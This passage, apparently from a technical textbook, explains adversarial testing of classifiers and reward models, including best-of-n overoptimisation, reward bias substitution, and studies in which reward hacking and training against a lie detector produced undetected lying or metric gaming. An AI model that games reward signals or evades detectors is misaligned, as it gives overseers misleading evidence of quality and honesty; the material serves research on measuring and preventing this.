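Random sampling finds failures only as often as they occur, but a search can construct a failing request that nobody has sent. As with counterfactual edits, someone has to check that the label still holds after the search edits a request. If the search deletes the word "bomb" and the detector's verdict changes, the new verdict may be correct for the edited request.

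### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known adversarial searches target image classifiers. A program adjusts each pixel slightly, in whichever direction raises the score of a wrong label. The result is an *adversarial example*, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier mislabels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the small changes alter real patterns that help predict the label but that people cannot see. Earlier researchers had tended to regard these errors as flukes.

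To test this, they chose a new class for each training image and altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the new label, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The table shows the networks' accuracy on those photographs for two standard image collections.

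| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the second row, the visible content of a training image is almost unrelated to its label, so the networks must have learned mainly from the invisible changes. A small part of the accuracy may come from traces of visible features in those changes. In the third row, the visible content is misleading, because every dog has the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would learn to call dogs cats and get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who had doubted the results later replicated and extended them.

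The invisible patterns also predict the label in new photographs, so using them raises a classifier's held-out accuracy just as recognising ears and tails does. An accuracy of 95.3% therefore doesn't show how much a classifier relies on features that a person would accept as reasons for its verdict.

Researchers disagree about how meaningful the invisible patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images built to contain only these patterns. On one dataset, a network trained with labels kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy, while a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images, kept only 14.1%. Both kept more than 85% when trained on the visible features instead. They conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

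### Best-of-n as a search

Any method that uses a reward model to improve answers also searches for answers that the reward model overrates, as happened with the policy that collapsed under RRM-32B. The simplest such method is best-of-n selection, which takes n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n makes the search stronger.

Researchers usually measure the strength of a search by its *KL distance* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the selected answers with the policy's ordinary ones. If the policy writes answer y with probability p(y), and selection returns it with probability q(y), then

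KL distance = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y))

where log is the natural logarithm. The distance is zero if selection changes nothing.

For best-of-n, the distance has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score and write u for an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL distance is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. For these answers log u averages −1/n, which gives

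KL distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Suppose a policy has two possible answers and writes each half of the time. Selection can at most raise the better answer's probability from 50% to 100%, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when each answer is very unlikely, which is usually true of long answers.

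### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as the search gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold one.

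Write d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the average gold score, measured from the original policy's average. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1, so R = d − 0.1d². The slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where quality peaks at 2.5. At d = 10, quality is back to its starting value, although the selected answers get higher reward model scores than at any smaller d.

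| Answers per prompt (n) | KL distance | d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.50 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n would never reach the peak in practice, and a tester who stopped at 60,000 answers would see only improvement. With a larger b, the peak comes at a smaller n. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting point at d = a/b, where the KL distance is four times as large. If quality peaked at n = 100, it would take about 5 million answers per prompt to lose the whole gain.

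Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R(d) = d(a − b log d), and moved the policy much further for the same change in score. Knowing what KL distance is safe for best-of-n therefore doesn't help much in determining what is safe for reinforcement learning.

Held-out results were of some use in this experiment. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss did about equally well at n = 1,000, whether that loss came from model size or the amount of training data. But these reward models all had the same design and learned from the same gold model, so they may also have relied on the same proxies.

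### What later work has changed

The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for several reward models on school mathematics problems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a reward model adds the same constant to every true score, so every score is wrong but the best answer still ranks first.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as the reward model chooses from a larger number of answers, n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that the curve never turns more than once, which is too strong. Suppose an answer at position u on the reward model's ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), has a true quality of u³ − 1.92u²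 + 1.08u, which rises, falls and rises again as u increases. Average quality is then 0.150 with no selection, 0.160 at n = 2, 0.151 at n = 10 and 0.158 at n = 100. The theorem does hold if true quality turns at most once along the ranking. Without that assumption, a result at one value of n may not show whether quality rises or falls at larger values.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these methods. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

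Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In an idealised model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance. Once K passes about log M, further search brings no benefit and may do harm. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 only raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the distance. In experiments with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the peak gain grew with M much as predicted. For the smallest reward model, though, a formula without the square root fitted almost equally well. The experiments did not include training a policy.

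*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models' held-out accuracy with the results of training policies on their judgments. The reward models judged pairs of short stories. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on held-out pairs. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge saved partway through its training, with 79.2% held-out accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

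A strong search can exploit the reference as well as the detector under test. The reference here, the gold model, may have favoured the verdict-only judges because it was a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When another language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge 42 times, which is close to chance. In one of the eight comparisons, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line, even though the gold model rated them highly.

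### Correcting one bias and retesting

When a search exposes a proxy, a developer usually tries to remove it and test again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) explains why passing the second test is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to an answer's score for being long and 0.3 for sounding confident. It scores a long, hesitant answer higher than a short, confident one that is equally correct. After the developer removes the effect of length, the model gets a perfect result on an invariance test for length, but it now scores the short answer higher because that answer sounds confident. A policy trained on these scores will learn to sound confident instead of writing long answers.

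The paper's main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a penalty for each token. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
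| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the correction worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less clear whether this happened because the reward model favored confident answers, since the penalty could also have done the damage by leaving less room to work out a fact or express doubt.

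The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed test collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. The proof holds the reward model, the correction and the test collection fixed, and changes only the policy that the developer will train. Every test score stays the same, but the outcome of training differs.

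A published correction for length bias in reward models shows how a test score can mislead. When the researchers pooled answers to all the prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

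The paper proposes running best-of-n or brief training with the corrected reward model, then measuring true quality and several other features, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published studies of corrections it surveyed reported all the necessary evidence. Even this test can rule out a shift only to the features someone measured.

### What a pass or a failure shows

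A detector passes an adversarial test when a search of a particular kind and strength finds no failure. If the reward model overrates none of 60,000 random answers from a policy, overrated answers very probably make up less than one in 20,000 of that policy's output. A stronger search could still find them. In the earlier example of PPO training, the odds of an overrated answer rose by a factor of 485 million. An answer that the policy produces once in a million has only a 6% chance of appearing among 60,000, but the same increase in odds would raise it to more than 99% of the output.

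Training a language model against a lie detector is also a search for inputs where the detector fails. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that reinforcement learning could produce either honesty or undetected lying. The result was honesty when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training that did not use new answers from the model kept deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates.

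Ordinary noise can cause a failure even when the detector does not rely on a proxy. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, only one point better than average, because high scores tend to include positive errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. With this kind of noise, the selected answers are worse than their scores suggest, but their true quality still rises with the score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, for which a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

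Another possible cause of adversarial examples is interference between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "harmful" by 0.05. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the harm score, but activating all 100 at that strength adds 1.0. Ordinary inputs rarely activate them all together, but a search can find inputs that do. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether this training reduced overlap, and only indirectly. Researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples.

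A detector's failures are more likely to come from a predictive feature of the data if the same inputs also fool a second detector trained separately on similar data. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, the original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images, as one would expect if the networks used the same patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images, so those failures did not come from a predictive feature of the data.

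Sometimes the failures suggest the proxy. *Optimizing the Score* describes an automatic search for better prompts that raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its explanations matched the expected ones. The explanations had copied the expected vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. When the cause is less obvious, the tester can look for a feature that many failures share, then vary that feature in counterfactual pairs made from new inputs.
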